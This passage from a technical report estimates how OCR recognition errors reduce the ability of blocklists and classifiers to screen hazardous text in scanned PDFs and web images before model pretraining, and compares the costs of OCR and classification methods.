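Length also affects the blocklist, because O'Brien's rule of two terms per document applies however long the document is. In their main training data, 8.42% of documents reached two terms at an average length of about 1,200 tokens. If the terms were scattered at random at that rate, about 99% of 17,000-token documents would reach two. The real figure would be lower because the terms cluster in biomedical writing, but the blocklist would still clear a far smaller share of long PDFs than of web pages. The strong filter would remove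 every PDF that the blocklist didn't clear. Counting terms within a moving window of a few pages would keep the rule closer to its original strictness and still catch two terms on neighbouring pages.

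## What recognition errors do to a hazard classifier

Recognition errors do the most harm at the first stage of a hazard filter, because one wrong letter can stop a blocklist term from matching. Scattered mistakes should have less effect on a learned classifier, which uses the whole passage. The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from tests on toxic language, book genres and medical topics, not weapons.

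### The chance that a listed term survives

Suppose OCR software gets each character wrong with probability *c*, and each error is independent of the others. A term of *L* characters matches the blocklist only if the software gets every character right:

$$P(\text{term survives}) = (1 - c)^L$$

The best model in FineBooks' test on old printed books had a character error rate of 2.4%. "Laboratory fume hood", a harmless placeholder for a listed term, has 20 characters including spaces. At that error rate, the probability that the model transcribes the whole phrase correctly is 0.976^20, or about 0.62.

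O'Brien's filter sends a document to its classifier only if at least two listed terms match. Suppose a page contains "laboratory fume hood" and "splash-proof goggles", each 20 characters long, once each. The software must read both terms without error for the page to reach the classifier, and the chance of that is about 0.38. The filter would therefore miss this page more often than not, even though the software read nearly 98% of characters correctly.

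A page with five such terms is much safer, because any two will do. If *s* is the chance that one term survives, the chance that at least two of the five survive is:

$$1 - (1-s)^5 - 5s(1-s)^4 \approx 0.92$$

The result depends heavily on the error rate:

| Character error rate | One term survives | Two terms on the page, both match | Five terms on the page, at least two match |
|---|---|---|---|
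| 0.6% | 89% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 2.4% | 62% | 38% | 92% |
| 7% | 23% | 5% | 33% |

Both added error rates come from tests on eighteenth-century print. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model on similar material, and its error rate on single lines was then 0.6%. The 7% is the average for older OCR text in the collection that *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* used.

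### Real errors cluster

OCR errors follow patterns. Vesalainen and colleagues compared a version of Qwen, a vision-language model, with TrOCR, a model built for text recognition. TrOCR got 0.82% of characters wrong on colour scans and 1.46% on black-and-white ones. Once TrOCR made a mistake in a line, it tended to keep making them. Both models repeatedly confused the same similar-looking letters.

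When recognition errors cluster on certain pages, some documents become easier to screen and others harder. Suppose the average error rate is still 2.4%, but four pages in five have a rate of 0.5% and the fifth has 10%. A page with two 20-character terms has a 66% chance of reaching the classifier, up from 38%, because most pages are nearly clean. For a page with five terms, the chance falls from 92% to 82%, because the terms on a bad page tend to be misread together and extra terms help less.

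Repetition may also help less than expected. If each of two terms appears three times and the errors are independent, at least one copy of each is read correctly about 89% of the time. But if an unusual typeface causes the same mistake every time, all three copies of a term are misread and the chance drops back to 38%.

Recognition models could also misread the terms on O'Brien's blocklist more often than the words around them. Qwen made fewer errors than TrOCR, but it sometimes replaced a difficult word with a plausible one. On one line, it wrote "merely enforced" where the page had "rigorously enforced". The blocklist's rare terms are among the hardest to guess from context.

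Even so, real keyword searches do better than the formula predicts. Van Strien, Beelen and colleagues searched for 2,949 nouns in the OCR and human-corrected versions of 30,509 newspaper articles (*Assessing the Impact of OCR Quality on Downstream NLP Tasks*, 2020). Their scores imply that when the two versions were more than 90% similar, character by character, the OCR version returned about 85% as many articles as the corrected one. This fell to 74% at 80–90% similarity, 59% at 70–80% and 43% for the rest. The counts include some false matches, so the share of correct articles found was slightly lower.

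If 10% of characters are wrong, the best case in the 80–90% group, the formula gives even a four-letter word only a 66% chance of being read correctly. The searches probably did better because they needed only one correct copy of a word in each article, and because errors cluster. A blocklist would probably do worse than these searches, since technical terms are often long and O'Brien's rule requires two of them.

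### What errors do to a learned classifier

A classifier like O'Brien's ModernBERT divides text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) points out that a misread word can get a different ID from the correct one. For example, "eyewash" might be split into "eye" and "wash", and the misreading "eyevvash" into "eye", "vv" and "ash". The classifier then has to interpret the unfamiliar pieces from context.

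In *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents*, Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues (2023) tested whether word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, place a misspelling close to the correct word. They trained the embeddings on Caribbean newspapers from the 18th and 19th centuries and checked 110 frequent misspellings. The correct word was among the misspelling's five nearest neighbours in 48% to 64% of cases when each whole word was a token, but in only 37% to 41% when the tokens were smaller pieces, which most current language models use.

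These embeddings represent a word the same way in every sentence. Newer classifiers use the surrounding words, so they should recover more. Hassan, Wong and Woh (2026) provide some evidence of this in *The Signal in the Noise*. They first trained a simple word-count classifier to sort summaries of COVID-19 papers into prevention, treatment and epidemiology. When they added artificial OCR errors to the text, the classifier's average F1 score across the three topics fell only from 0.773 to 0.765.

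However, the artificial errors rarely damaged technical terms. The chance of an error in a word was 0.15 divided by the square root of its length, so a 20-letter word had a 3% chance. The survival formula gives the same word a 38% chance at a 2.4% character error rate.

Hassan and colleagues also tested BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text, on 103 abstracts with real extraction errors. Correcting the spelling made no clear difference to its scores. They take this as a sign that BioBERT tolerates mild noise. That is plausible, but the sample was small and may have contained too few errors to affect the scores.

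More text makes the task easier. Researchers from the University of Amsterdam and the National Library of the Netherlands trained several classifiers to identify the genre of Dutch books from either OCR text or a clean version. According to KB Lab, the library's research site, the classifiers using OCR text often did slightly better, and the best classifier was right more than 93% of the time. The resulting paper, *Is your OCR good enough?* (2021), gives the answer "Probably so". But signs of a book's genre appear throughout the text, so a classifier can still identify it when many words are lost, whereas one badly scanned page could remove most of the evidence of a hazardous procedure.

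Errors can also hide how words relate to one another. Van Strien and colleagues ran a grammar parser on OCR text and on the corrected text, then compared the results. For neighbouring words, the parser found the same relations 82% of the time in the best OCR text and 57% in the worst. For words more than five tokens apart, the figures were 57% and 9%. A classifier can often identify a subject from individual words, but it may need the relations between distant words to tell instructions from a general discussion of the same subject.

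Results on clean text don't reliably show which classifier will work best on text with OCR errors. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) tested how well language models extract items such as names and totals from documents, and found that their ranking could change when the text contained OCR errors.

### Celadon, a toxicity filter for OCR text

The closest published case is a filter for toxic language in old books and newspapers. It was part of the work on Common Corpus, an open pretraining corpus of about two trillion tokens (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025). Many of the corpus's historical documents are OCR transcripts.

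Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, first tried an existing toxicity classifier trained on modern web text, but it did badly. It gave a toxicity score of 0.99 out of 1 to a Bible passage about food and tithes, and 0.97 to a French text about church bells that was full of capital letters and garbled accents.

These examples are false alarms, and Arnett and colleagues don't report how common they were or how much toxic text the classifier missed. OCR errors are only one possible cause. The team suspected that archaic language also caused false alarms, and noticed that the classifier reacted strongly to words such as "army". They cite Borenstein and colleagues as evidence that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate, but that study tested word embeddings, not a toxicity classifier.

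The team then built a new classifier, a small language model called Celadon. They took about two million text samples in nine languages from Common Corpus and ran a correction model over those with OCR errors. Llama 3.1 scored each sample from 0 to 3 for five kinds of toxic content. Most samples contained nothing toxic, so the team left out many of the harmless ones and trained Celadon on 640,808 samples.

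They tested it on another 133,000 or so. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because a classifier can score well by giving nearly everything a 0. In the training data, 97.9% of samples scored 0 for bias about disability. The team therefore also reported a weighted accuracy, which takes the uneven spread of scores into account:

| Type of content | Accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 73.4% |
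| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 74.5% |

The paper gives all five sets of results the same heading, so the labels here follow the order in which it lists the categories.

Llama also labelled the test passages, so these figures measure how often Celadon agrees with Llama. People scored only 15 passages, which the team used to choose Llama and improve its instructions. Arnett and colleagues intended Celadon as a quick first check before a larger model reviews suspicious text, and it was about 40 times faster than Llama. They didn't test the old classifier on the same samples or give Celadon clean and OCR versions of the same passage. The results therefore can't show how much Celadon improved on the old classifier, or how much OCR errors still reduce its accuracy.

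Garbled or archaic text can lower a classifier's score, but it can also raise it, as the old classifier's false alarms show. Because O'Brien's filter uses a low threshold, it can still remove a hazardous page whose score OCR errors have lowered, but it could also remove many harmless old scans. A developer would need to measure both effects on pages with known labels.

### Looser matching

The simplest remedy is to require only one matching term in OCR transcripts instead of two. At a 2.4% error rate, a page with two 20-character terms would then reach the classifier about 85% of the time, up from 38%, but more harmless pages would reach it too.

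Approximate matching is more selective. It accepts a string that differs from a listed term by a few edits. If errors are independent, the chance that both terms on the page match rises from 38% to about 84% with one allowed error per term, and to about 98% with two.

Fuzzy matching works best for long terms. Few ordinary phrases are within two edits of "laboratory fume hood", but "hood" is only one edit from "food" and "wood". The number of allowed edits should therefore increase with the length of the term, with exact matching for the shortest ones.

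Hassan and colleagues used similar precautions in a spelling corrector. For each unknown word, it finds known words within two edits and chooses between them using word frequencies and the neighbouring words. It leaves alone words of three letters or fewer and identifiers such as "IL-6", and changes a word only when the evidence for the replacement is clearly stronger than for the original. It corrected 94.6% of the artificial errors in a set of 2,104 test cases and made no harmful changes to words that were already right.

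In the topic test, this correction raised the simple classifier's F1 score from 0.765 to 0.772, recovering about 80% of the loss. The gain was small, and the lower bound of its 95% confidence interval was 0.0001. Correction could help exact matching more, because it could restore a listed term that would otherwise not match.

Approximate matching can't recover a missing paragraph or find a term that the OCR model has replaced with a completely different word, as Qwen did with "rigorously".

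### Training on noisy text

A developer can also train the classifier on text with OCR errors, so that it learns what damaged terms look like. The Dutch results suggest that a classifier can do well when its training and test texts contain similar errors. But the researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same kind of text, so the results don't show how well a classifier trained on clean text would classify a bad transcript.

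A developer could create examples with recognition errors from a hazard classifier's existing training documents by turning them into page images, adding blur and other scanning defects, and running the same OCR software that it uses on the corpus. Each transcript would keep its original label, so experts wouldn't have to label it again. The transcripts would also contain skipped lines and scrambled columns, which randomly changing letters can't imitate. The test set should still include real scans, since artificially damaged pages may be easier to read.

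### Correcting the transcript

Language models can correct OCR text without the page image, but the results vary greatly by language. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* tested seven models on English books from the 18th century and Finnish newspapers and journals from 1836 to 1918. The table shows how much each model reduced the character error rate. A negative figure means the text got worse.

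| Model | English | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.7% | −47.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.6% | −19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.2% | −24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | −65.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.3% | −68.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −14.9% | −76.5% |

None of the open models officially supported Finnish, and all the Finnish pages used Fraktur type, so language alone may not explain the gap. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

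GPT-4o's improvement in English would cut a 7% error rate to about 2.9%. By the survival formula, this would raise the chance that two 20-character terms both match from 5% to 30%, but the filter would still miss most pages with only two terms.

When correcting text, the Llama models added explanations to their answers, and Llama 3.1 70B made the English text worse overall until the researchers removed the explanations. Passages of 200 to 300 words gave better results than shorter ones, probably because they provided more context.

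The test also excluded the worst OCR failures. The researchers first removed the 8.6% of English pages whose OCR text didn't match the correct text well enough, often because one of the two lacked a large block of text. A model that receives only the transcript can't restore words missing from it, and may invent words if it tries.

### Reading the page again

A second reading of the image can recover missing text. In *Bootstrapping AI*, Backer and Hyman (2025) compared rereading the image with correcting only the text, using 1,000 letters from the files of Samuel Gompers, an American union leader. The scans were good, but the original office copies were hard to read. Tesseract, an older OCR program, had an average character error rate of 20.1%. GPT-4o reduced this to 17.1% by correcting Tesseract's text, and to 9.2% by reading the images. Llama 3.2 achieved 7.3% from the images.

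Backer and Hyman also trained smaller models to correct the text. These models raised the average error rate above Tesseract's, but a larger share of the words in their output was correct, and names were easier to identify. Backer and Hyman argue that historians should prefer this kind of precision, because they are used to gaps in their sources but can't accept invented text. The opposite is true for hazard screening, where missing words do more harm than invented ones.

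To avoid rereading every page, a developer needs a way to find the bad ones. Many OCR programs give each word a confidence score. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues compared Tesseract's scores with its actual word error rates on three sets of historical pages. The correlations ranged from −0.84 to −0.95, so pages with low confidence usually had more errors. The team then used the scores to estimate the quality of almost five million pages, most of which had no correct transcript for comparison.

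Confidence scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so each model needs its own cutoff. A more serious problem is that the software scores only the words it outputs. If it skips half a page and reads the rest well, its average confidence will still be high. A developer would also need a separate check for missing text, such as the ink comparison described earlier.

Another easy check is to count visibly damaged words. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of old Polish text, flagged words with signs of damage, such as a digit joined to a letter or a long word without vowels. It flagged 1.83% of words in the OCR text and 0.26% in carefully transcribed books. The difference suggests that about 1.57% of the OCR words were damaged. This method misses errors that produce another real word.

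The second reading should come from a different kind of system. On scanned clinical reports, *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives* (2025) found that Tesseract often failed on blurred or shadowed text, while docTR, another OCR program, had trouble with tilted pages. If two systems each misread 2.4% of characters and their errors were independent, a 20-character term would be correct in at least one transcript 85% of the time, compared with 62% for one system. Real systems share some weaknesses, so the gain would be smaller. The filter should check both transcripts, because keeping only the better-looking one could discard the only correct copy of a term.

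### Why errors matter more on the pixel route

Because the filter and the model share a transcript only on the text route, the same OCR error can have different effects on the two routes:

| OCR error | Text route | Pixel route |
|---|---|---|
| Misread term | The filter may miss the page, and the model trains on the misspelling | The filter may miss the page, and the model trains on an image of the correct term |
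| Skipped paragraph | The paragraph reaches neither the filter nor the model | The filter misses the paragraph, but the model trains on it |
| Invented paragraph | The invented text reaches both | The invented text reaches only the filter and may cause a false alarm |

Shared errors don't make the text route safe. At a 2.4% character error rate, about 89% of five-letter words are intact, and a language model can often work out the rest from context. Two misread terms could make the classifier miss a page while leaving almost all of its instructions readable. *Wieszcz-XIX* trained language models from scratch on its OCR text, in which far more words were intact than damaged.

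The text route can also lose its advantage if the developer screens the transcript before a correction model improves it, because the training text will then be cleaner than the text the classifier screened. Arnett and colleagues avoided this by correcting their samples before Llama labelled them. A developer that corrects its OCR text should run the hazard classifier on the corrected version, and preferably on the original too, in case the correction removed a term.

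When a model trains on the page images themselves, the gap between the text the filter receives and what the model can learn depends on why the OCR failed. If a scan is too blurred for the OCR software, the model may not be able to learn much from it either. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) found that damage to an image also affects vision-language models that read it directly, especially when it contains charts, tables or diagrams. The gap is likely to be widest on clear pages where the software skips a column or treats a screenshot as a picture, because every word is still legible in the training image.

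Image size also affects whether the filter screens the same text the model learns from. If the developer shrinks pages for training but runs OCR on the full-size scans, the filter may get small print that the model can't read. If OCR uses the smaller images, the model may be able to learn from words that OCR misses. A developer could check for this by having the trained model transcribe a sample of pages and comparing the results with the transcripts used for screening.

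## What it costs to read and screen a corpus

Reading every PDF that Hugging Face sent to OCR would cost roughly $0.9 million at a 2025 price for open software. Running a small classifier over the resulting text would cost about $11,000. A developer who trains on the transcripts has to pay for the OCR anyway, so screening adds only the cost of the classifier.

### Speed and price by method

Recent OCR models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers often rent by the hour. The price per page is the hourly rate divided by the number of pages read in an hour. In February 2025, Poznanski and colleagues put the rate at $2.69 an hour for Nvidia's H100 GPU and $1.89 for the older A100. Hugging Face ran RolmOCR at 5.17 pages a second on an H100. At that speed and the $2.69 rate, a million pages would take about 54 hours and cost about $145.

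Programs that read the text layer need only ordinary processors (CPUs). Hugging Face timed several of them on 1,519 pages and kept each process under 2 GB of memory. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026), a study of text extraction from scientific PDFs, gives cloud rates of $0.0000131 per second for a processor core and $0.00000222 per second for a gigabyte of memory. The CPU prices below are calculated from those rates and Hugging Face's timings, assuming one core per process.

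Most of the 2026 speeds come from *LightOnOCR* (Taghadouini, Cavaillès and Aubertin, 2026), which ran several models over the 1,403 pages of olmOCR-Bench on one H100. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a report on OCR models for Brazilian Portuguese, collected the commercial prices. Prices marked "about" are calculated from speeds and hourly rates, and their dates are those of the hourly rates.

| System | Speed | Price per million pages | Price date |
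|---|---|---|---|
| pypdfium2 (text layer) | 0.0043 seconds a page, CPU | about $0.08 | September 2026 |
| PyMuPDF4LLM (text layer) | 0.19 seconds a page, CPU | about $3 | September 2026 |
| Docling, sped up by Hugging Face | 1.39 seconds a page, CPU | about $24 | September 2026 |
| Docling, standard | 2.50 seconds a page, CPU | about $44 | September 2026 |
| Nougat (2023) | 6 pages in 19.5 seconds, A10G GPU | not priced | n/a |
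| RolmOCR (2025) | 5.17 pages a second, H100 | about $145 | February 2025 |
| olmOCR, first version | 3.9 pages a second, H100 | $190 | February 2025 |
| DeepSeek-OCR (2025) | 200,000 pages a day, A100 | about $227 | February 2025 |
| LightOnOCR-2 (2026) | 5.71 pages a second, H100 | about $131 | February 2025 |
| olmOCR 2 | 3.28 pages a second, H100 | about $228 | February 2025 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | 2.14 pages a second, H100 | about $349 | February 2025 |
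| dots.ocr | 0.88 pages a second, H100 | about $849 | February 2025 |
| GPT-4o, batch mode | n/a | $6,240 | February 2025 |
| Amazon Textract, Google Vision | n/a | $1,500 | March 2026 |
| Mistral OCR 3 | n/a | $2,000 | March 2026 |
| Google Document AI | n/a | $30,000 | March 2026 |

olmOCR's $190 allows for 20% of pages needing a second attempt. The calculated prices don't, and with the same allowance RolmOCR would cost about $174.

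The fastest text-layer reader is more than 300 times as fast as Docling because it doesn't analyse the layout. For OCR models, size is a poor guide to speed. PaddleOCR-VL, with 0.9 billion parameters, was slower than olmOCR 2, with 7 billion. Taghadouini and colleagues ran each model with its developers' own software and recommended settings, so the software may explain some of the difference. Their own model, LightOnOCR-2, finished the benchmark in about four minutes, which is too short to show how a job lasting weeks would go.

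Higher prices don't guarantee better transcripts. On the Brazilian Portuguese benchmark in *DharmaOCR*, olmOCR 2 scored 0.823 out of 1, while the four commercial OCR services scored between 0.574 and 0.686.

The most capable general-purpose models cost far more. Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues assumed a price of $15 to $50 per million output tokens in *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (August 2026). For pages with 1,000 tokens of text, that is $15,000 to $50,000 per million pages, before any charge for input.

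### Why similar models can differ in price

The figures in *DharmaOCR* imply a price of about $2,680 per million pages for olmOCR 2, 14 times the $190 that Poznanski and colleagues gave for the first version. Both teams used an L40S, one of Nvidia's cheaper GPUs. The hourly rate accounts for a factor of 2.8, because Poznanski and colleagues assumed $0.79 and the DharmaOCR team paid about $2.24 for a cloud machine. Speed accounts for the remaining factor of 4.9, because the first version took about 0.9 seconds a page in a pipeline built for large batches and olmOCR 2 took 4.3 seconds in the DharmaOCR team's setup.

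The two teams also used different documents, but settings alone can change the price a great deal. When the *DharmaOCR* team moved its 7-billion-parameter model to a faster H200 GPU and tuned the software, the price fell from $1,328 to $788 per million pages, even though the new GPU cost more than twice as much per hour. Hugging Face ran RolmOCR at 3.04 to 4.1 pages a second, depending on the software that ran the model, and raised the speed to 5.17 by stopping repetition loops early. At the February 2025 rate, switching from the slowest setup to the fastest would cut the price from $246 to $145 per million pages.

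Another option is to rent a hosted service. The software page for olmOCR 2, which Poznanski and colleagues released in October 2025, lists three providers that charge $0.07 to $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.15 to $0.20 per million output tokens. If each page took 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a million pages would cost $290 to $400.

Prices based only on speed also leave out the time when a rented GPU isn't reading pages. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* therefore divides the whole GPU bill, including time spent starting the machines, loading the models and waiting for work, by the number of documents produced.

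These numbers can be checked against a 2026 project in which Cargnelutti and colleagues processed 1,473,635 newspaper scans from the Boston Public Library. They used their own hardware and estimated that renting equivalent machines would have cost about $25,000, or nearly $17,000 per million scans. But newspaper pages hold much more text than most pages, and these scans averaged about 11,000 tokens each. The price also covers 15 processing steps, including OCR with two different programs.

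The main OCR model, dots.mocr, took 33% of the time, so its share of the cost is about $8,200, or $0.50 per million tokens. At that rate, a million ordinary pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $500. Cargnelutti and colleagues assumed about $1.88 an hour for each L40S. At the $0.79 that Poznanski and colleagues used, the same pages would cost about $210. This is close to olmOCR's $190, so that price seems realistic for a developer who can rent GPUs cheaply and keep them busy.

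### Reading the PDFs in Common Crawl

Hugging Face counted files, so a cost estimate needs an average number of pages. CCpdf, an earlier collection from Common Crawl, has 14.5 million pages in 1.1 million files, or about 13.2 pages per file. If the 368.8 million files that Hugging Face sent to OCR have the same average length, they contain:

$$368.8 \text{ million} \times 13.2 \approx 4.9 \text{ billion pages}$$

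At RolmOCR's speed, reading them would take:

$$\frac{4.9 \text{ billion}}{5.17 \times 3{,}600} \approx 260{,}000 \text{ H100 hours}$$

A thousand H100s could do this in about 11 days. The table gives the cost of this job and some alternatives, using the prices above.

| Job | Pages | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| olmOCR on the 368.8 million files sent to OCR | 4.9 billion | $0.92 million |
| olmOCR on all 1.29 billion files | 17 billion | $3.2 million |
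| Sped-up Docling on the other 918.5 million files | 12.1 billion | $0.3 million |
| pypdfium2 on the other 918.5 million files | 12.1 billion | about $900 |

Sending only some files to OCR, as Hugging Face did, and using Docling for the rest would cost about $1.2 million, well under half the price of running OCR on everything. The small classifier that chooses the route handles about 7.8 files a second. If that speed was measured on one core, sorting all 1.29 billion files would add only about $3,000.

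Reading the 4.9 billion pages with Textract or Google Vision would cost about $7.3 million at March 2026 prices. GPT-4o in batch mode would have cost about $30 million in February 2025.

The number of pages per file is the weakest part of the estimate because it comes from CCpdf, which drew on a single crawl. A rough check gives a similar number. FinePDFs documents average about 6,300 tokens, and Taghadouini and colleagues found about 475 tokens on an English page, which implies about 13 pages per document. But the files sent to OCR may be longer than average. If they averaged 26 pages, reading them would cost about $1.8 million.

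The estimate also leaves out downloading and storing the files. Hugging Face recovered 826 terabytes of PDFs by downloading them again, and the team had to move the work to other machines after discovering that transfers were expensive on its network setup.

### Comparison with training a model

Few developers publish how many GPU hours they used to train their largest models, and the best-known figures are from 2024. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, and DeepSeek reported 2.79 million hours on the similar H800 for DeepSeek-V3. Reading the 4.9 billion pages would take about 0.8% of Meta's total hours, or 9% of DeepSeek's. Reading all 1.29 billion files would raise those shares to about 3% and 33%.

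Reading a corpus can take more compute than training a small model. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, which took 32 H100s six to seven days, or about 5,000 H100 hours. Reading the 4.9 billion pages would take about 50 times as many H100 hours.

A small developer would read only the pages it planned to use, but reading each page would still take much more GPU time than training on it. That training run processed about 33,000 tokens a second on each GPU, while RolmOCR produces about 2,500 if pages average 475 tokens. Each OCR token therefore takes about 13 times as much GPU time to produce as to train on. A larger model needs more computation for each training token, but reading a page takes the same amount, so OCR becomes a smaller share of the total.

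### Classifying costs much less than reading

An OCR model runs its decoder once for each token of a transcript. A text classifier processes a whole passage in one pass and produces only a few scores, so it can be much faster.

Arnett and colleagues ran Celadon, their toxicity classifier for historical text, on 100,000 samples in five minutes on an H100. This is about 333 samples a second, or 64 times the number of pages RolmOCR could read in the same time. If each sample were about as long as a page, classifying all 4.9 billion pages would take about 4,100 H100 hours and cost $11,000 at the February 2025 rate. Reading them with RolmOCR would take about 260,000 hours.

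Using a large language model as the classifier would remove much of this advantage. Llama took 205 minutes on the same 100,000 samples, or about eight a second. For page-length samples, it would need more than 60% as much GPU time as the OCR.

Cargnelutti and colleagues timed reading and classifying in the same project, on one machine. The table shows the average time for a batch of 200 newspaper issues.

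| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| OCR with dots.mocr | 28.62 |
| OCR with Tesseract | 16.48 |
| Sorting text into 12 subjects | 5.04 |
| Matching text against lists of terms | 2.17 |
| Classifying the type of item from its text | 1.01 |

The matching step searched for terms about race, immigration and citizenship, much as a hazard filter searches for technical terms on a blocklist. The subject classifier is the closest equivalent to a hazard classifier. Together, these two steps took about a quarter as long as OCR with dots.mocr. The gap is smaller than expected from Celadon's speed, perhaps because the newspaper project used different models and hardware.

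O'Brien and colleagues found that creating a complete hazard filter and running it on 550 billion tokens took 0.83% as much computation as training their model. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 H100s, or 2,880 H100 hours. At 475 tokens a page, the 4.9 billion pages would contain about 2.3 trillion tokens. Filtering them at the same rate would take about 12,000 H100 hours, or 5% of the time needed for OCR.

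That could be too low for PDFs, because the blocklist would send a larger share of long documents to the classifier.

A developer can also save money by removing duplicates before classifying. In the English part of FinePDFs, removing exact text duplicates reduced the number of documents from 582.7 million to 363.7 million, so a classifier run afterward has 38% fewer documents to score. On the pixel route, the developer would still need a record of the duplicates.

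### Single images from the web

Most web images contain little or no text, so running a full OCR model on all of them would waste money. A developer can first run a cheap test for text, then run OCR only on the images where the test finds some.

Estimates of the test's cost vary widely. *DocHRL* (2026), a study of low-cost document classification, estimates that running ResNet-50, a small image-recognition network, costs about $0.09 per million images. This July 2026 figure is based only on the model's own speed on a cheap GPU. A real project took much longer per image. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes extracting pictures from Harvard Library's digitised books, reports that a model for correcting their orientation took 2 days and 23 hours to process 16.7 million images on one GH200, an Nvidia chip that includes an H100-class GPU. At the February 2025 H100 rate, this is about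 $11 per million images.

Neither model was detecting text, but a model that checks images for text could be similar in size. The higher figure is safer for planning because loading and decoding billions of image files also takes time.

The table gives a rough total cost for one example, LAION-2B. It uses Lin and colleagues' counts of the dataset's images, a cost of $11 per million images for the test, and olmOCR's cost of $190 per million images sent to OCR.

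| Images sent to OCR | Number | Test and OCR together |
|---|---|---|
| All images, with no test | 1.99 billion | $378,000 |
| Any image with text | 1.08 billion | $228,000 |
| The tenth with the most text | 199 million | $61,000 |
| Only images with more than 100 words | 40 million | $30,000 |

A test that only detects whether an image contains text saves about 40%, while one that estimates the amount of text saves much more. The last row assumes a perfect test, so with a real one a developer would need to send more images to OCR to avoid missing dense pages. Sending a tenth of the collection would allow five images for every one with more than 100 words. The OCR costs in the first two rows are probably too high, since an image with three words needs far fewer output tokens than a full page.

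An older OCR program, such as Tesseract, could count the words in each image, and that count could be used to choose which images a better model reads. *DocHRL* puts the cost of Tesseract at $1.40 per million small images, or about $2,800 for all of LAION-2B. Large, crowded images would cost more. In the newspaper project, Tesseract took more than half as long as dots.mocr.

### Costs a developer has already paid

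On the text route, the training budget already covers downloading the files and converting them to text. Screening the 4.9 billion pages adds an estimated $11,000 at Celadon's speed, or about $33,000 at the speed of O'Brien's filter. The developer should save the raw transcripts before cleaning them, because running OCR again to recover deleted text would cost as much as the first run.

Some of the classifier's computation is also needed only once. About 70% of the computation for O'Brien's filter went into preparing training examples and training the classifier. Running the finished filter took about 0.25% as much computation as training the language model. A developer who already filters web text could use the same classifier on OCR transcripts, with some extra training on text with recognition errors.

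On the pixel route, the developer has already paid to download the files and turn the pages into images, but may not have paid to extract any text. Doing so for born-digital PDFs would add little to the cost, since a fast text-layer reader could process all 918.5 million files for about $900. Its output would have more layout problems than Docling's, but the developer needs it only for screening. Nearly all the extra cost comes from scans, at about $0.92 million for the files Hugging Face sent to OCR.

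Developers who train on page images can avoid part of that cost by screening published transcripts of the same pages. FinePDFs is public, although its text has already been cleaned. Cargnelutti and colleagues also released the text that both OCR programs produced from their newspaper scans.

Rereading doubtful pages adds to the cost of either route. Rereading a tenth of the 4.9 billion pages would cost about $92,000 with another open model at olmOCR's price, or at least $7.3 million with a leading general-purpose model at August 2026 rates. The higher figure is about eight times the cost of first reading the whole set.

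## How much hazard screening OCR makes possible

With current software, OCR screening might catch about 60% of the hazardous scanned pages in a large collection of web PDFs. That estimate depends on two assumed numbers, and the true share could be far lower or somewhat higher. The hazard classifier's performance on recognised text is the least certain part. OCR extracts only text, so a developer who trains on page images also needs a way to screen diagrams and photographs.

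### The five conditions and their objections

The case for OCR screening depends on all five conditions set out at the start. Training data must contain plenty of text that exists only in images, models must learn from that text, OCR must recover it, the classifier must classify it correctly, and the screening must be affordable. If all five hold, a developer who already filters text has the same reason to filter text in images.

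Recent disclosures make it more likely that leading developers train on the web's many scans as images. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than a billion training images, mentions diagrams and "text-bearing images", and names document-hosting services among the main sources of crawled data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, also reports more than a billion images, and says that some training data came from physical texts the company acquired. Anthropic must have scanned those texts, but the summary doesn't specify whether the model received them as characters or as page images.

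Neither company estimates how many of its images show full pages of writing, or how much of that writing is hazardous. The hazardous share is probably tiny, but it could still matter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from only a small subset of training documents. If they are right, a model could learn something from a few pages that it wouldn't learn from the rest of the corpus.

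The second condition has the most awkward evidence against it, because the models that learned to draw invented jersey numbers almost never stated them in text. That result may not apply to models that read pages, especially if they also train on transcripts, so it doesn't establish that writing in images is safe to leave in. The developer also has to decide before training, when reading a page costs about a fiftieth of a cent, because removing the knowledge afterwards may not work.

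OCR fails most often on tables, charts and labels inside figures, which is where the quantities on a technical page tend to be. These errors matter less for screening than for a chemist using the transcript, because the classifier only has to recognise the subject, which the surrounding paragraphs usually reveal. Removing the page then removes its table too. A table that fills a whole page has no surrounding paragraphs, so the classifier needs to score that page together with its neighbours.

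The fourth condition is the hardest to defend. A toxicity classifier trained on modern web text did badly on old OCR transcripts, and a hazard classifier trained on clean scientific papers could do the same. Arnett and colleagues showed, by building a new classifier, that training on text from the corpus itself is practical at scale, but we can't infer from this how many hazardous pages such a classifier would miss.

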